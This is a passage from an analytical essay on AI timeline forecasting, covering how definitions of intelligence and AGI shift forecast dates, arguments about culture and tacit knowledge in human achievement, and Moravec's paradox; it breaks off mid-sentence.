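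The best-known attempt to put all intelligence on one scale comes from Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), they gathered about 70 definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers and found three recurring ideas: an agent interacts with an environment, succeeds or fails at some goal, and can adapt to different goals and environments. They combined these into one definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

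Their formal version gives each agent a number:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and the sum runs over all environments that a computer program could describe. V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simpler environments count for more. An environment whose shortest description is ten bits longer gets about a thousandth of the weight.

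The formula shows that a single scale is possible, but forecasters can't use it. No procedure can calculate K in general, and its value depends on the programming language, so changing the language can change which of two agents ranks higher. Nobody has calculated a human's score either. Chilson and Schwitzgebel object more broadly that any model that produces a score by weighting goals and environments has a rival that is about as plausible and produces a very different score. Legg and Hutter grant that it is hard to argue that one definition is objectively correct, though they think some are clearer and more general than others.

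Scores on AI benchmarks tend to rise together. That is why Ho, Denain and colleagues could place models on one capability scale, and why Zhang and colleagues needed only three dimensions to describe six benchmarks. Forecasters can therefore reasonably describe one language model as "more capable" than another. But these scales come from the pattern of abilities among models. People have a different pattern, so the scale may have no point that marks the human level. IQ tests have the reverse problem, because they rely on the pattern among people. Even if puzzle-solving goes with other abilities in humans, a high IQ score doesn't imply that a language model has those abilities.

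Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, trace much of the disagreement to assumptions that researchers seldom state. Realists think intelligence is one universal capacity and read smooth scaling laws as progress towards it. Pluralists think there are many capacities that cannot be ranked against one another, so they read the same curves as improvement on particular tests. Desert ants, for example, find their way home by keeping track of distance and direction, which works on open sand but would fail in a forest. A realist would say that ants and people solve the same problem, path planning, in different ways, whereas a pluralist would say that they solve different problems and only a human observer treats them as one.

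Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge a problem with pluralism: if every successful adaptation counts as intelligence, the word no longer distinguishes anything. Forecasters can make compute-based forecasts without resolving the debate over pluralism, but they need a stated set of tasks and some relation between compute and performance on them.

### From cognitive ability to getting things done

The philosopher Magnus Vinding separates two things that people call intelligence. One is an individual's cognitive abilities, which IQ tests try to measure. The other is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, which is close to Legg and Hutter's definition. Cognitive ability helps with nearly any goal, but sending a spacecraft to the Moon also takes factories, launch sites and the work of thousands of people.

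An argument can begin with one meaning and end with the other:

- AI systems will soon surpass people in intelligence.
- Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.
- So AI systems will soon surpass people at achieving goals in a wide range of environments.

The evidence for the opening claim usually comes from cognitive tests, but the conclusion is about power over the world. The human side of the comparison also changes, from one person at a desk to people who can use everything their society has built and learned.

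I. J. Good, a colleague of Alan Turing, avoided part of this slide in his 1965 argument for an "intelligence explosion". He argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual activities could, by definition, design better machines. Someone must still make the machines from those designs, which costs almost nothing for software but requires a fabrication plant for chips. How much this matters depends on whether thinking is the main bottleneck to progress, and Vinding doubts that it is.

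### What definitions of AGI disagree about

Two people who both forecast "AGI" may not be forecasting the same thing. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) compares influential definitions of the term and finds disagreement on nearly every point. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar proposed a test in which an AI must turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months, which a system confined to a computer could pass. Steve Wozniak's test requires a physical machine, because it must go into an ordinary American home and make coffee. Researchers at Google DeepMind left physical tasks out of their definition.

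Definitions also differ on whether AGI must think as people do, and whether the comparison is with one person or a whole society. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research*, list eight meanings of "general", including the variety of tasks a system can do, the variety of data it accepts, and its performance on tasks it hasn't seen in training. They argue that sharing the term "AGI" gives an "illusion of consensus", and that researchers should pursue specific goals instead.

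Blili-Hamelin and colleagues regard these as disagreements about values, because calling something intelligent partly expresses approval of it. If so, no experiment could settle which definition is right, but a forecaster can still use one. Doctors decide what blood pressure to treat partly by weighing harms and benefits, but they can still measure a patient's blood pressure. Similarly, whether a machine can make coffee is a question of fact, even though values may explain why someone cares about it.

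Chilson and Schwitzgebel would drop the sequence from narrow AI through AGI to superintelligence. They call AI "strange intelligence", meaning that it combines superhuman ability with errors few people would make, and they expect it to become very capable without ever being humanlike overall. This is a good reason not to wait for a humanlike machine as a warning sign. They also expect people to keep some advantages for as long as human and machine architectures differ. That prediction is less secure, because a system with a different architecture will probably have a different pattern of abilities but could still be better than people at everything on a given list.

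### The claim that AGI is already here

In early February 2026, *Nature* published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, the four academics whose views Johnson describes. They argue that current language models already have general intelligence. They look for breadth (ability across many domains) and depth (strong performance within them). They don't require perfection or mastery of every field, since no individual has either, and they don't require a humanlike mechanism.

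Chen and colleagues sort the evidence for general intelligence into tiers of increasing difficulty. The lowest, which they call Turing-test level, covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a 2025 experiment at their university, judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual humans. The expert tier includes olympiad medals and PhD-level problems, and the superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries. Chen and colleagues hold that frontier models meet the Turing-test and expert tiers, and that we credit people with general intelligence on weaker evidence.

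The comment concedes that general intelligence has no sharp boundary. It reasons from clear cases, with humans on one side and pocket calculators on the other, according to *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Daily Nous' collection of philosophers' reactions. This is a fair way to handle vagueness, but it is less helpful for a multidimensional concept, because a language model isn't simply partway along a line from calculators to people.

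Several replies attacked Chen and colleagues' definition. Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, noted that they start from the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, then dismiss the requirement of a body as biased towards humans. He suggested that if humans set the standard, it should include controlling a body. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI", and it objects even more to their question than to their answer.

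Others objected to judging intelligence by behaviour. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the claim to functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by what it does. Tim Maudlin, also on Daily Nous, used the old counterexample of a look-up table big enough that it could in principle give the right typed answer to every typed question, though nobody would call it intelligent. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argues that we don't need intelligence to explain the behaviour of language models, because we know that they produce their output by statistically optimised prediction of tokens. He would accept AGI only on evidence that the known mechanism could not fully account for what the system does, which seems to rule out any machine that people designed and understood.

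These philosophical objections have little bearing on a compute-based forecast, whatever their merits. A look-up table that did the work of every engineer would change the economy as much as a thinking machine that did the same work.

The reply from Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, matters more to forecasters because it concerns performance. They say AGI originally meant flexible and reliable competence in unfamiliar situations, and that Chen and colleagues have weakened it to success on benchmarks. In one study they cite, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. They often agreed, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgment while the models gave confident ratings. If test scores hide differences like this, passing a test will take less compute than doing the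 job.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite a projection that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and evidence that only a minority of firms have earned meaningful returns from it. Here they come close to shifting between Vinding's two senses, in the opposite direction, because small economic effects might mean either that models lack general ability or that firms are slow to reorganise around them.

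Both sides accept that models score well on examinations, but human-level AI has arrived only by Chen's standard, not by Quattrociocchi's. These models have not brought about anything comparable to the Industrial Revolution, so if Chen and colleagues are right, their "human-level" is a different target from the one Cotra set out to forecast.

### Doing without the phrase

Forecasters can reply that they never needed "human-level" as a target. Cotra's target was a model that could speed up economic growth tenfold, and Davidson's takeoff model uses the share of cognitive tasks that AI can perform. In 2005 the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test", which measures progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably.

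Targets like these remove the ambiguity and make the vagueness manageable. People may argue over whether a machine does a particular job acceptably, but a few disputed jobs won't change the total much. Economic targets also provide a way to weight tasks, by what employers pay for them.

Those weights change. In 1800 most of the world's workers farmed. If we use the jobs of that year as the measure, machines have already automated most human labour in rich countries, but people moved into other work, and farming now has a small weight. A forecast about the share of work that AI can do therefore needs a base year. Weighting by pay also leaves out unpaid work such as caring for relatives. That omission is a good reason not to call the result a measure of intelligence, though someone who only wants to predict economic effects can accept it.

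The larger problem is that economic outcomes depend on more than the model. Employers have to adopt the system, regulators have to permit it, and it has to be cheap enough to run. A benchmark score is easier to relate to compute, but developers can train for the benchmark, and a high score may have little practical effect. FLOP requirements are therefore less useful for predicting when we will reach targets that are closer to what people care about.

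### How far the definition moves the date

Two questions on the forecasting site Metaculus show the effect of definitions. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* requires a single system that can pass a fairly easy Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT (an American college entrance exam), and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The question about the first "general" system requires it to answer questions at an expert level, program well, direct a robot in assembling a complicated model car, and pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who try to expose the machine.

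The October 2025 medians below come from the page for the "weakly general" question (Anthony, 2020), and the later medians come from a list on Metaculus.

| Question | October 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First weakly general AI | October 2027 | 3 September 2027 |
| First general AI | June 2033 | 8 November 2030 |
| Gap | 5 years 8 months | 3 years 2 months |

The exact dates are unstable. Another Metaculus list, from June 2026, gives 23 June 2028 for weakly general AI, nearly ten months later than the summer date in the table. But in both columns of the table, the harder definition adds several years, even though the forecasts come from the same site and probably from many of the same people. The middle half of the September 2027 forecast for weakly general AI runs from September 2026 to November 2029, so changing the definition moves the median by about the width of that range.

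The forecast date for "weakly general" AI can depend as much on the wording of the question as on what AI systems can do. The SAT condition allows fewer than ten such exams in the system's training data, which is hard to guarantee for a model trained on much of the web. Part of the remaining wait may reflect conditions like this one, so the date is a misleading measure of progress.

Forecasts for a still stricter definition are much later. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, defines AGI as AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert forecast was 2050, and the median forecast among superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) was 2047.

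Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the experts' chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 40%, so their median date would be later than 2050. The institute's dates are some 15 to 20 years later than those for Metaculus's "general" system, but the definition may not explain the whole gap, because different people made the forecasts.

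### How much vagueness widens a forecast

None of this is a reason to expect advanced AI earlier or later. If a forecaster replaces one threshold with a range centred on it, measured in orders of magnitude, the range of dates widens but the median stays about where it was. Choosing a stricter or looser target moves the date, but the vagueness of "human-level" gives no reason to prefer either.

The widening may also be small, because Cotra's compute requirement was already extremely uncertain. The medians of her anchors run from 10^28 to 10^41 FLOP. If the standard deviation of that uncertainty is four orders of magnitude and the target's vagueness adds an independent uncertainty of one order of magnitude, the total is √(4² + 1²), or about 4.1 orders of magnitude. Vagueness matters far more for short-range forecasts. If one person predicts AGI in 2028 and another in 2031, the difference is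 no larger than the gap between Metaculus's two questions, and they may agree completely about what AI will be able to do in each year.

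## Culture and accumulated knowledge

Unlike vagueness in the target, the objection from culture would move brain-based forecasts later if it is right. What people can do depends on the languages, techniques and tools they inherit, and on a division of labour among millions of others. An estimate of one brain's computation covers only the learner who takes all this in. A machine that matches the brain's compute may therefore still be far from matching what an adult in a modern society can do.

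Cotra's lifetime anchor starts from 10^24 FLOP, the computation one brain performs over about 32 years. This total leaves out the operations of the other brains that produced the knowledge a person learns. Someone who spends those years among teachers, textbooks and laboratories may become a chemist, but the same brain, performing the same number of operations on an uninhabited island, would not rediscover the periodic table.

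### Five kinds of tool

Magnus Vinding makes the objection at length in his book *Reflections on Intelligence* (2016). He uses "intelligence" to mean the ability to achieve goals, not cognitive ability alone, and argues that people achieve goals with tools, including the brain. Sotala lists five kinds of tools in *Disjunctive AI scenarios*, a 2017 essay on the book. The last column of the table applies the list to a trained AI model.

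| Kind of tool | Examples | Does training supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Recognising faces, processing language | Largely, given suitable data |
| Anatomical | Vocal cords, hands | No |
| Physical | Hammers, telescopes, power stations | No, though a model can operate machines that people connect to it |
| Cultural | Languages, ideas, ways of thinking | As far as the training data record them |
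| Societal | Manufacturers, online shops, delivery companies | No, though a model can use their services |

Nobody could make a laptop or even a pencil alone, but people can buy them. Similarly, an AI system that works for a company needs no factories of its own as long as somebody will fill its orders. The lack of societal tools is a serious obstacle for a machine that has to manage without human cooperation, but a much smaller one for a machine that takes over jobs in the existing economy, which is closer to what Cotra and Davidson set out to forecast.

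*The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) similarly separates an individual's cognitive capacity from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems with the help of things like technological artefacts. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) traces human achievement to large communities of knowledge, which depend on language and especially on writing. *When Machines Improve Machines*, an excerpt from Vinding's book, adds that engineers already design new machines with software that does calculations no person could do.

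### Thirty humans and thirty chimpanzees

Vinding imagines a tribe of thirty humans and a tribe of thirty chimpanzees, and thinks they would "rule the Earth about equally little". In his view, humans differ mainly in their capacity to accumulate information, especially through language. He calls that capacity almost useless by itself, and thinks it became powerful only because millions of people used it together.

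The comparison depends on what the thirty humans know. A band of foragers with fire, spears and a language is far more capable than any group of chimpanzees. Such bands had reached Australia, the Arctic and the Americas before anyone farmed, while chimpanzees never left tropical Africa. Those foragers had inherited techniques developed over thousands of years, as Vinding could point out, but his comparison then requires thirty humans who have inherited none, and nobody has observed such a group.

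The closest evidence probably comes from Nicaragua. From the late 1970s, new schools there brought together deaf children who had no common sign language, and within a few years the children had created one. Younger pupils then made its grammar more regular. The children had homes, families and a school, so this was not a test of people without culture, but it suggests that a fairly small group of human children can start building the culture that Vinding says makes the difference.

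Chimpanzees have local traditions. The Psychologist, a British magazine, reports that chimpanzees in West Africa crack nuts with hammers and anvils while those in East Africa don't, though how such differences arise is disputed. Vinding accepts that animals use and even shape tools, but he claims that only humans keep improving on their ancestors' inventions.

### Henrich's evidence

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) collects much of the evidence for the importance of inherited knowledge. One case is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran short of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people made cakes from nardoo, a fern that can destroy vitamin B1 in the body unless prepared properly. The explorers made nardoo cakes too, apparently without some of the steps, and grew weaker despite eating plenty of them. Burke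 and Wills died, but their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

Another case is bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Tukanoan people in the Colombian Amazon make it safe over several days by scraping, grating, washing, boiling and waiting. Boiling is enough to remove the bitter taste but not all the poison, and the harm from what remains may take years to appear. An intelligent cook who dropped the tedious steps would therefore see nothing wrong. The people who follow the procedure don't need to know why it works, and reasoning from what they can observe might well lead them to a worse procedure.

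Henrich also argues that a population can be too small to keep its skills. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia roughly 10,000 years ago, and by the time Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had a much simpler toolkit than the mainlanders and no longer made bone tools. In Henrich's account, people copy skills imperfectly, so a little skill is lost in each generation, and a small population produces too few exceptional practitioners to make up the loss. Other researchers dispute this explanation because people may also give up tools they no longer need, and studies of whether population size affects the complexity of tools have had mixed results.

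Michael Muthukrishna and Henrich apply the same reasoning to invention in *Innovation in the collective brain* (2016). They argue that new ideas come mostly from luck, recombining existing ideas and small improvements. They conclude that the rate of innovation depends on how many people are in contact, how accurately they copy one another and how much they differ, and that exceptional individuals matter less than we tend to think.

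Henrich's book has a simple model of the effect. Let p be a person's chance of making some invention alone, n the number of friends the person can learn from, and c the chance of successfully copying a friend who has the invention. A person goes without it only by failing to invent it and failing to copy it from every friend, so in the long run the share of the group that has it, q, satisfies

q = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − cq)^n

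Henrich compares two tribes, the "Geniuses" and the "Butterflies". The Geniuses are inventive but have one friend each, while the Butterflies are a hundred times less inventive but have ten friends each. The last row changes one of his assumptions.

| Group | Chance of inventing | Friends | Chance of copying | Share with the invention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geniuses | 1 in 10 | 1 | 1 in 2 | 18% |
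| Butterflies | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1 in 2 | 99.9% |
| Geniuses who copy perfectly | 1 in 10 | 1 | Certain | 100% |

The comparison between the tribes supports Vinding, since the better-connected group wins easily even though its inventors are much worse. But the last row matters for AI, because a developer can copy a trained model exactly, so every later copy can have what one copy learns in further training. Human groups need many contacts partly because people teach and learn imperfectly, and machines may need them much less.

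Muthukrishna and colleagues ran a laboratory test of the claim about contacts, in which each "generation" of participants learned to use an image editor from the previous one. Groups whose members could learn from five predecessors improved over ten generations, while groups whose members could learn from only one did not. Brains and time were the same in both groups, so the difference came from the number of teachers. The experiment is a small model of a civilisation, since it covered only ten short sessions with one program.

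### Children and apes on the same tests

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, studied the abilities humans have before culture has had much time to change them. They gave 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tasks involved tracking hidden rewards, comparing quantities and working out causes. The social tasks involved copying a solution, communicating, and recognising what someone was looking at or trying to do.

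If humans simply have more general intelligence than apes, the children should have outperformed the apes by about the same margin on both kinds of task. If humans have evolved special skills for taking part in culture, which Herrmann and colleagues call the cultural intelligence hypothesis, the children should have been ahead mainly on the social tasks.

| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
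|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks, average | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Social tasks, average | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Reaching a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |

The averages fit the cultural hypothesis well, but single tasks affect them a lot. The stick task had only one trial, and chimpanzees did far better at it than children. Without it, the children's physical average would be about 73% and the chimpanzees' about 67%. Without the copying task, the gap on social tasks would shrink from 38 percentage points to about 20. Stick use is a natural thing to test in chimpanzees, and an inconvenient result is no reason to drop a task, but the exact equality on physical tasks is partly an accident of which tasks the team included.

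Herrmann and colleagues themselves suggest that humans may instead be special in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. Their evidence is that the children also did better on the causal tasks that didn't require handling tools, such as using a noise to infer where a reward was.

The study also compares toddlers with much older apes, since the chimpanzees were ten years old on average. We can't infer from it how a ten-year-old human without culture would do, and the children had already been using language for about a year. But it shows fairly clearly that human children are much better than apes at learning from others well before they go to school.

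### What still depends on the brain

Herrmann's result supports the claim that humans succeed through culture, but it also indicates that a large part of the advantage lies in the individual learner. The apes lived in close contact with people, who fed and cared for them, but this exposure to human culture did not make them learn as the children did.

Vinding and his critics largely agree on the facts. His *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020) describes the human brain as "by far the most cultural brain of all", and his *Response to a Conversation on "Intelligence"* calls it a necessary but insufficient tool for nearly everything we do. Culture explains the difference between people today and people 20,000 years ago, whose brains were much like ours, while the brain explains why humans and not chimpanzees built up that culture. Which of them accounts for human achievement therefore depends on what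 one compares, and the same is true of how much AI progress is due to compute.

An AI system trained on human writing is a new kind of learner in an existing culture, so the comparison with chimpanzees may be more apt than Vinding allows. Lukas Gloor, in the conversation to which Vinding was responding, suggested that a species above some threshold of intelligence can gain all the benefits of culture. Vinding replies that no single threshold exists, because people benefit from culture to different degrees and through many different traits, including good looks. That objection is fair, but a machine might still pass the important thresholds. The learner's abilities are also not fixed beforehand. An orangutan researcher argues in Scientific American that learning from others makes both apes and humans more intelligent.

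In a 2020 essay, Vinding also doubts that AI will be as far beyond us as we are beyond chimpanzees. Humans went from no symbolic language to advanced science, and from no cumulative technology to a great deal of it. Each was a step from zero to one, which can happen only once. He argues that we could understand a far more capable system in outline through physics, economics and game theory, whereas a chimpanzee has no concepts for understanding us. Even if he is right, this argument gives no reason to think that *human-level* AI is far away.

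Vinding also uses chess to question the idea that all humans have similar ability. Computers took more than four decades to go from beating a novice to beating Garry Kasparov. On the Elo scale, which predicts results from differences in rating, a beginner starts around 300, Magnus Carlsen reached 2882, and Vinding cites estimates of about 3600 for perfect play. The human range is wide, but a beginner and a champion differ mostly in training, so the example is better evidence that learned chess knowledge is important than that human brains differ greatly.

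### Chollet and Yudkowsky

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, made a version of the objection in *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). He argues that intelligence exists only as part of a larger system of body, environment and culture. Children who grow up without human company do not develop normal human intelligence. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have learned one language, no writing and little else. People with exceptionally high IQs do not gain exceptional power over the world. Chollet concludes that our environment is the bottleneck, and that a superhuman brain in a modern human body would probably achieve no more than a smart person.

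Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute answered him point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He asks why the same reasoning doesn't also prove that humans cannot be much more capable than chimpanzees, who also depend on their environment. He thinks we can learn little from the history of gifted people because all human brains have nearly the same design, and even John von Neumann's was not a hundred times larger than average or a million times faster. He adds that children may need human company only because it was always available as humans evolved. In that case, the input it provides could be small, and an engineer might be able to supply it in another way.

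Yudkowsky's most concrete evidence is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program. People had built up knowledge of Go over many centuries through games, books and teachers. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and surpassed all of that knowledge after three days of playing against itself. So, at least in Go, a machine did not need to inherit human culture.

But the program played nearly five million games in those three days, far more than any person could play in a lifetime. DeepMind could replace culture with computation because a computer can simulate Go perfectly and tell who has won. Nobody has a simulator like that for running a hospital or negotiating a treaty. Yudkowsky sees no sharp division between Go and more general problems, and there may be none in principle, but the availability of quick, accurate feedback is a large practical difference.

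He also cites a 1999 game in which Kasparov beat thousands of players coordinating over the internet with the help of four chess masters. Large groups of people often combine their abilities badly, so a machine might match a society with far less than the combined brainpower of its members. This is a good argument about committees, but it is weaker against Chollet, because Kasparov had himself learned from generations of earlier players, and voting on each move is a poor model of how scientists build on one another's work.

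Chollet and Yudkowsky were mainly arguing about whether AI could improve itself very quickly. Their debate also matters for compute-based forecasts, because a developer would need extra compute if a machine had to recreate human culture instead of inheriting it. A crude upper figure is 10^35 FLOP, since roughly 10^11 people have ever lived and each brain did about 10^24 FLOP over a lifetime. That is eleven orders of magnitude above the unadjusted lifetime anchor, and at the growth rate in Bio Anchors it would push the forecast date back by about 27 years.

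The figure overestimates how much thinking people did, because many of them died young and few spent their lives inventing things. It also falls within the range Cotra already considered, between her medium-horizon and long-horizon anchors. But it leaves out the information people got from the world through events such as harvests, shipwrecks and illnesses, which a developer can't obtain by buying chips.

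### Inheriting culture through text

The main reply to the objection is that AI systems don't have to recreate culture, because developers train them on it. The people who wrote the training text already did the work of discovering what is in it. In the Chinchilla law, this text counts as training data, and training compute already includes the operations used to process it.

On this view, the lifetime anchor needs no extra term for culture, because a human child and a language model both start with a general way of learning and then take in what others have found out. The model reads far more than any person but gets less of the other input a child receives, such as correction from teachers or years of handling objects.

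The reply is a strong answer to Vinding's tribes and Chollet's gifted hunter-gatherer, since nobody proposes to train a machine in isolation from human culture. But it depends on how much of that culture the data contains. Burke and Wills had nardoo and had seen the finished cakes, but they lacked a few steps of the procedure for making them. A written account that omitted the same steps would have left them no better off.

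### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Vinding argues that most of what people do in the economy is not written down. Workers on an oil rig know how to turn particular knobs and handles, and most people know how to read a face. Philosophers call this tacit knowledge, which we can use without being able to state it. Vinding thinks people can acquire most of it only through repeated trial and error, so a system can expand the economy only by working with people who already have it.

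Sotala found this argument compelling but thought AI progress had already weakened it by 2017. He observed that tacit knowledge is essentially pattern recognition, which deep learning does well. Computers were already better than people at recognising faces and were starting to match them at interpreting expressions. DeepMind had improved power efficiency at Google's data centres by 15%, even though Google's engineers had already optimised them heavily. Sotala expected such savings to pay for more sensors, which would supply more data and allow further savings.

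He also argues that companies will reorganise work so that it no longer requires the old knowledge. Amazon's software arranges warehouse goods in an order that makes little sense to people, then directs workers to them. If a company stops arranging its shelves for human memory, a machine doesn't have to learn how an experienced stockkeeper remembers them.

Much of this has held up. Sotala cites a rule of thumb that a deep-learning system needs at least ten million labelled examples to match people at a task. But language models can now do many tasks from a written instruction, because they have already learned most of what they need from general text. For other tasks, AI companies are doing roughly what he predicted by paying for expert examples and practice environments that turn tacit skill into data.

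His examples from industry have held up less well. He wrote that Foxconn was fully automating its factories and that Uber was seeking to replace its drivers. Foxconn still employs hundreds of thousands of people, and Uber sold its self-driving division in 2020. Other companies now run driverless taxis, so machines can learn to drive, but this took years of recorded driving and testing on real roads. The data centre was an unusually easy case because it was full of sensors and there was a single number to improve. Recognising an expression in a labelled photograph is also easier than knowing what it means during a negotiation.

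The high cost of expert data fits Vinding's argument better than Sotala's. It suggests that much professional judgement is still unrecorded in 2026, and that people can record it when someone pays for it.

Some tacit knowledge is specific to one workplace. A new employee doesn't know which supplier is unreliable or whose approval really counts, and learns over several months by asking and making mistakes. An AI system would have to learn these things too. This adds a period of learning after training, rather than raising the compute needed to train a capable model. The period may be shorter where the work leaves digital records. The need for this learning may partly explain the weak returns many firms have had from AI, which Quattrociocchi and colleagues take as evidence that the models lack general intelligence.

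### Whether models add to culture or only pass it on

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, accept that large models absorb human culture, but they conclude that it is a mistake to see the models as intelligent agents. They compare them to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. A market price, for example, condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number and loses most of the detail. A large model similarly condenses an enormous body of other people's writing, which its users can then search, combine and rewrite. Someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is in effect getting help from thousands of earlier job applicants.

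If this is right, scaling may give us better and better access to accumulated knowledge without giving us an agent. Farrell and colleagues hold that agents perceive a changing world, revise their models of it and set new goals, and that culture needs such individuals because "Without innovation, there would be no point to imitation". They expect large models to be most accurate about common situations and least accurate about rare or entirely new ones. They think more compute won't change this, but they see no reason in principle why some other artificial system couldn't perceive, revise its models and set goals as humans do.

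The comparison with markets describes well where a model's knowledge comes from, and it explains why the supply of human text matters so much to developers. It is less convincing as a limit on what models can do. Farrell and colleagues describe systems that estimate which words are likely to come next, with some adjustment from human ratings. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers rewards a model for correct answers, even if nobody has written the solution down before. A model trained this way still relies on inherited culture, as a mathematician does, but it no longer only reproduces the average of what people wrote.

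Systems built on language models have also produced new mathematical results. In 2023 DeepMind's FunSearch had a language model write short programs, ran each one, scored the output automatically and gave the best programs back to the model to improve. It found a cap set (a set of points with no three in a line) of 512 points in eight dimensions, where the largest known before had 496. In 2025 DeepMind's AlphaEvolve applied a similar method to more than fifty open mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution on about three-quarters of them and improved on it in about a fifth. It also found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the standard recursive method, based on Volker Strassen's 1969 work, takes 49.

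These are modest additions to mathematics, but they were not in the training data, so it is hard to argue that systems built on language models can only transmit culture. The model supplied variations and a separate program decided which were good, and Farrell and colleagues might object on that basis. But Muthukrishna and Henrich describe human innovation in much the same way. People recombine ideas and make small improvements, and their community keeps what works. Farrell and colleagues themselves hope that models will find connections across fields that no single person could see.

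FunSearch and AlphaEvolve also depended on researchers to choose the problems and write the programs that scored the answers. Where such a program exists, a developer can use more compute to search for new knowledge, much as DeepMind did in Go. People had no such test for the manioc procedure and established it by eating the results for generations. A model can reduce the number of drug or crop trials by suggesting better candidates, but each trial still has to run for as long as the patient or the plant takes to respond.

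## Perception and physical manipulation

Someone also has to give the patient the drug or put the plant in the ground. Some critics of compute-based forecasts think most human achievements take senses and hands as well as thought, and that a developer doesn't get either by buying chips. In answer to the claim that intelligence is humans' only advantage over lions, Vinding observes that an intelligent person without arms or legs could not escape from one.

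The lion example can support three separate claims:

- A machine needs a body in order to learn to think.
- A machine needs a body in order to act on what it thinks.
- A machine needs data about seeing, touching and moving in order to acquire physical skill, and more compute can't supply those data.

If machines can't learn to think without bodies, compute-based forecasts are wrong about nearly every target. The claims about action and physical skill matter only for targets that involve physical work.

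### Learning without a body

The idea that thinking depends on a body is as old as AI. Alan Turing wrote in 1948 that the sure way to build a thinking machine was to replace a man's parts with machinery and let the result roam the countryside, though he thought this was too hard with the technology of the time. In the 1980s the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks set out to build machines that sensed and acted without reasoning.

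Language models are strong evidence against the claim. Brooks concedes in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that they became proficient with language without the experience of the world that everyone had expected them to need. People wrote the training text, so the models had indirect access to what those people saw and felt. The models may still misunderstand some things that people learn by handling objects, but they can do mathematics and write programs without that experience.

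People with severe physical disabilities are evidence too. The Irish writer Christopher Nolan had almost no control over his body from birth. He typed with a stick attached to his forehead and published his first collection of poems and stories at 15. Nolan could see, hear and feel, so his case shows only that a person can learn to think without using their hands. He also relied on other people for nearly everything physical, as Vinding would expect.

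### Moravec's paradox

Hans Moravec, whose hardware forecast preceded Cotra's, wrote in *Mind Children* that computers could fairly easily match adults at draughts or intelligence tests, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. This observation is now called Moravec's paradox. For example, a chess-playing robot can choose a winning move more easily than it can pick up the piece.

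Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Natural selection has been improving sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, whereas he guessed that abstract thought was less than 100,000 years old. Seeing feels easy because we are all extremely good at it, but evolution has had little time to make us good at reasoning, so reasoning feels hard and a machine may not need to be very sophisticated to match us at it.

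Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, argues that a skill is hard to automate if it is evolutionarily old and getting better at it greatly helped an animal to reproduce. Age alone isn't enough, since animals have communicated for a very long time, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Communication doesn't meet the second condition because a gifted communicator gains little if the rest of the species communicates badly. Where a skill meets both conditions, selection should have brought nearly everyone close to the same high standard. Erdil therefore suggests looking at how far the best people outperform the median person with equal training. The larger the gap, the sooner he expects machines to take over the task. He predicts that AI will automate software engineering and the abstract parts of research before car repair, plumbing or surgery, though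 he describes this account as speculative.

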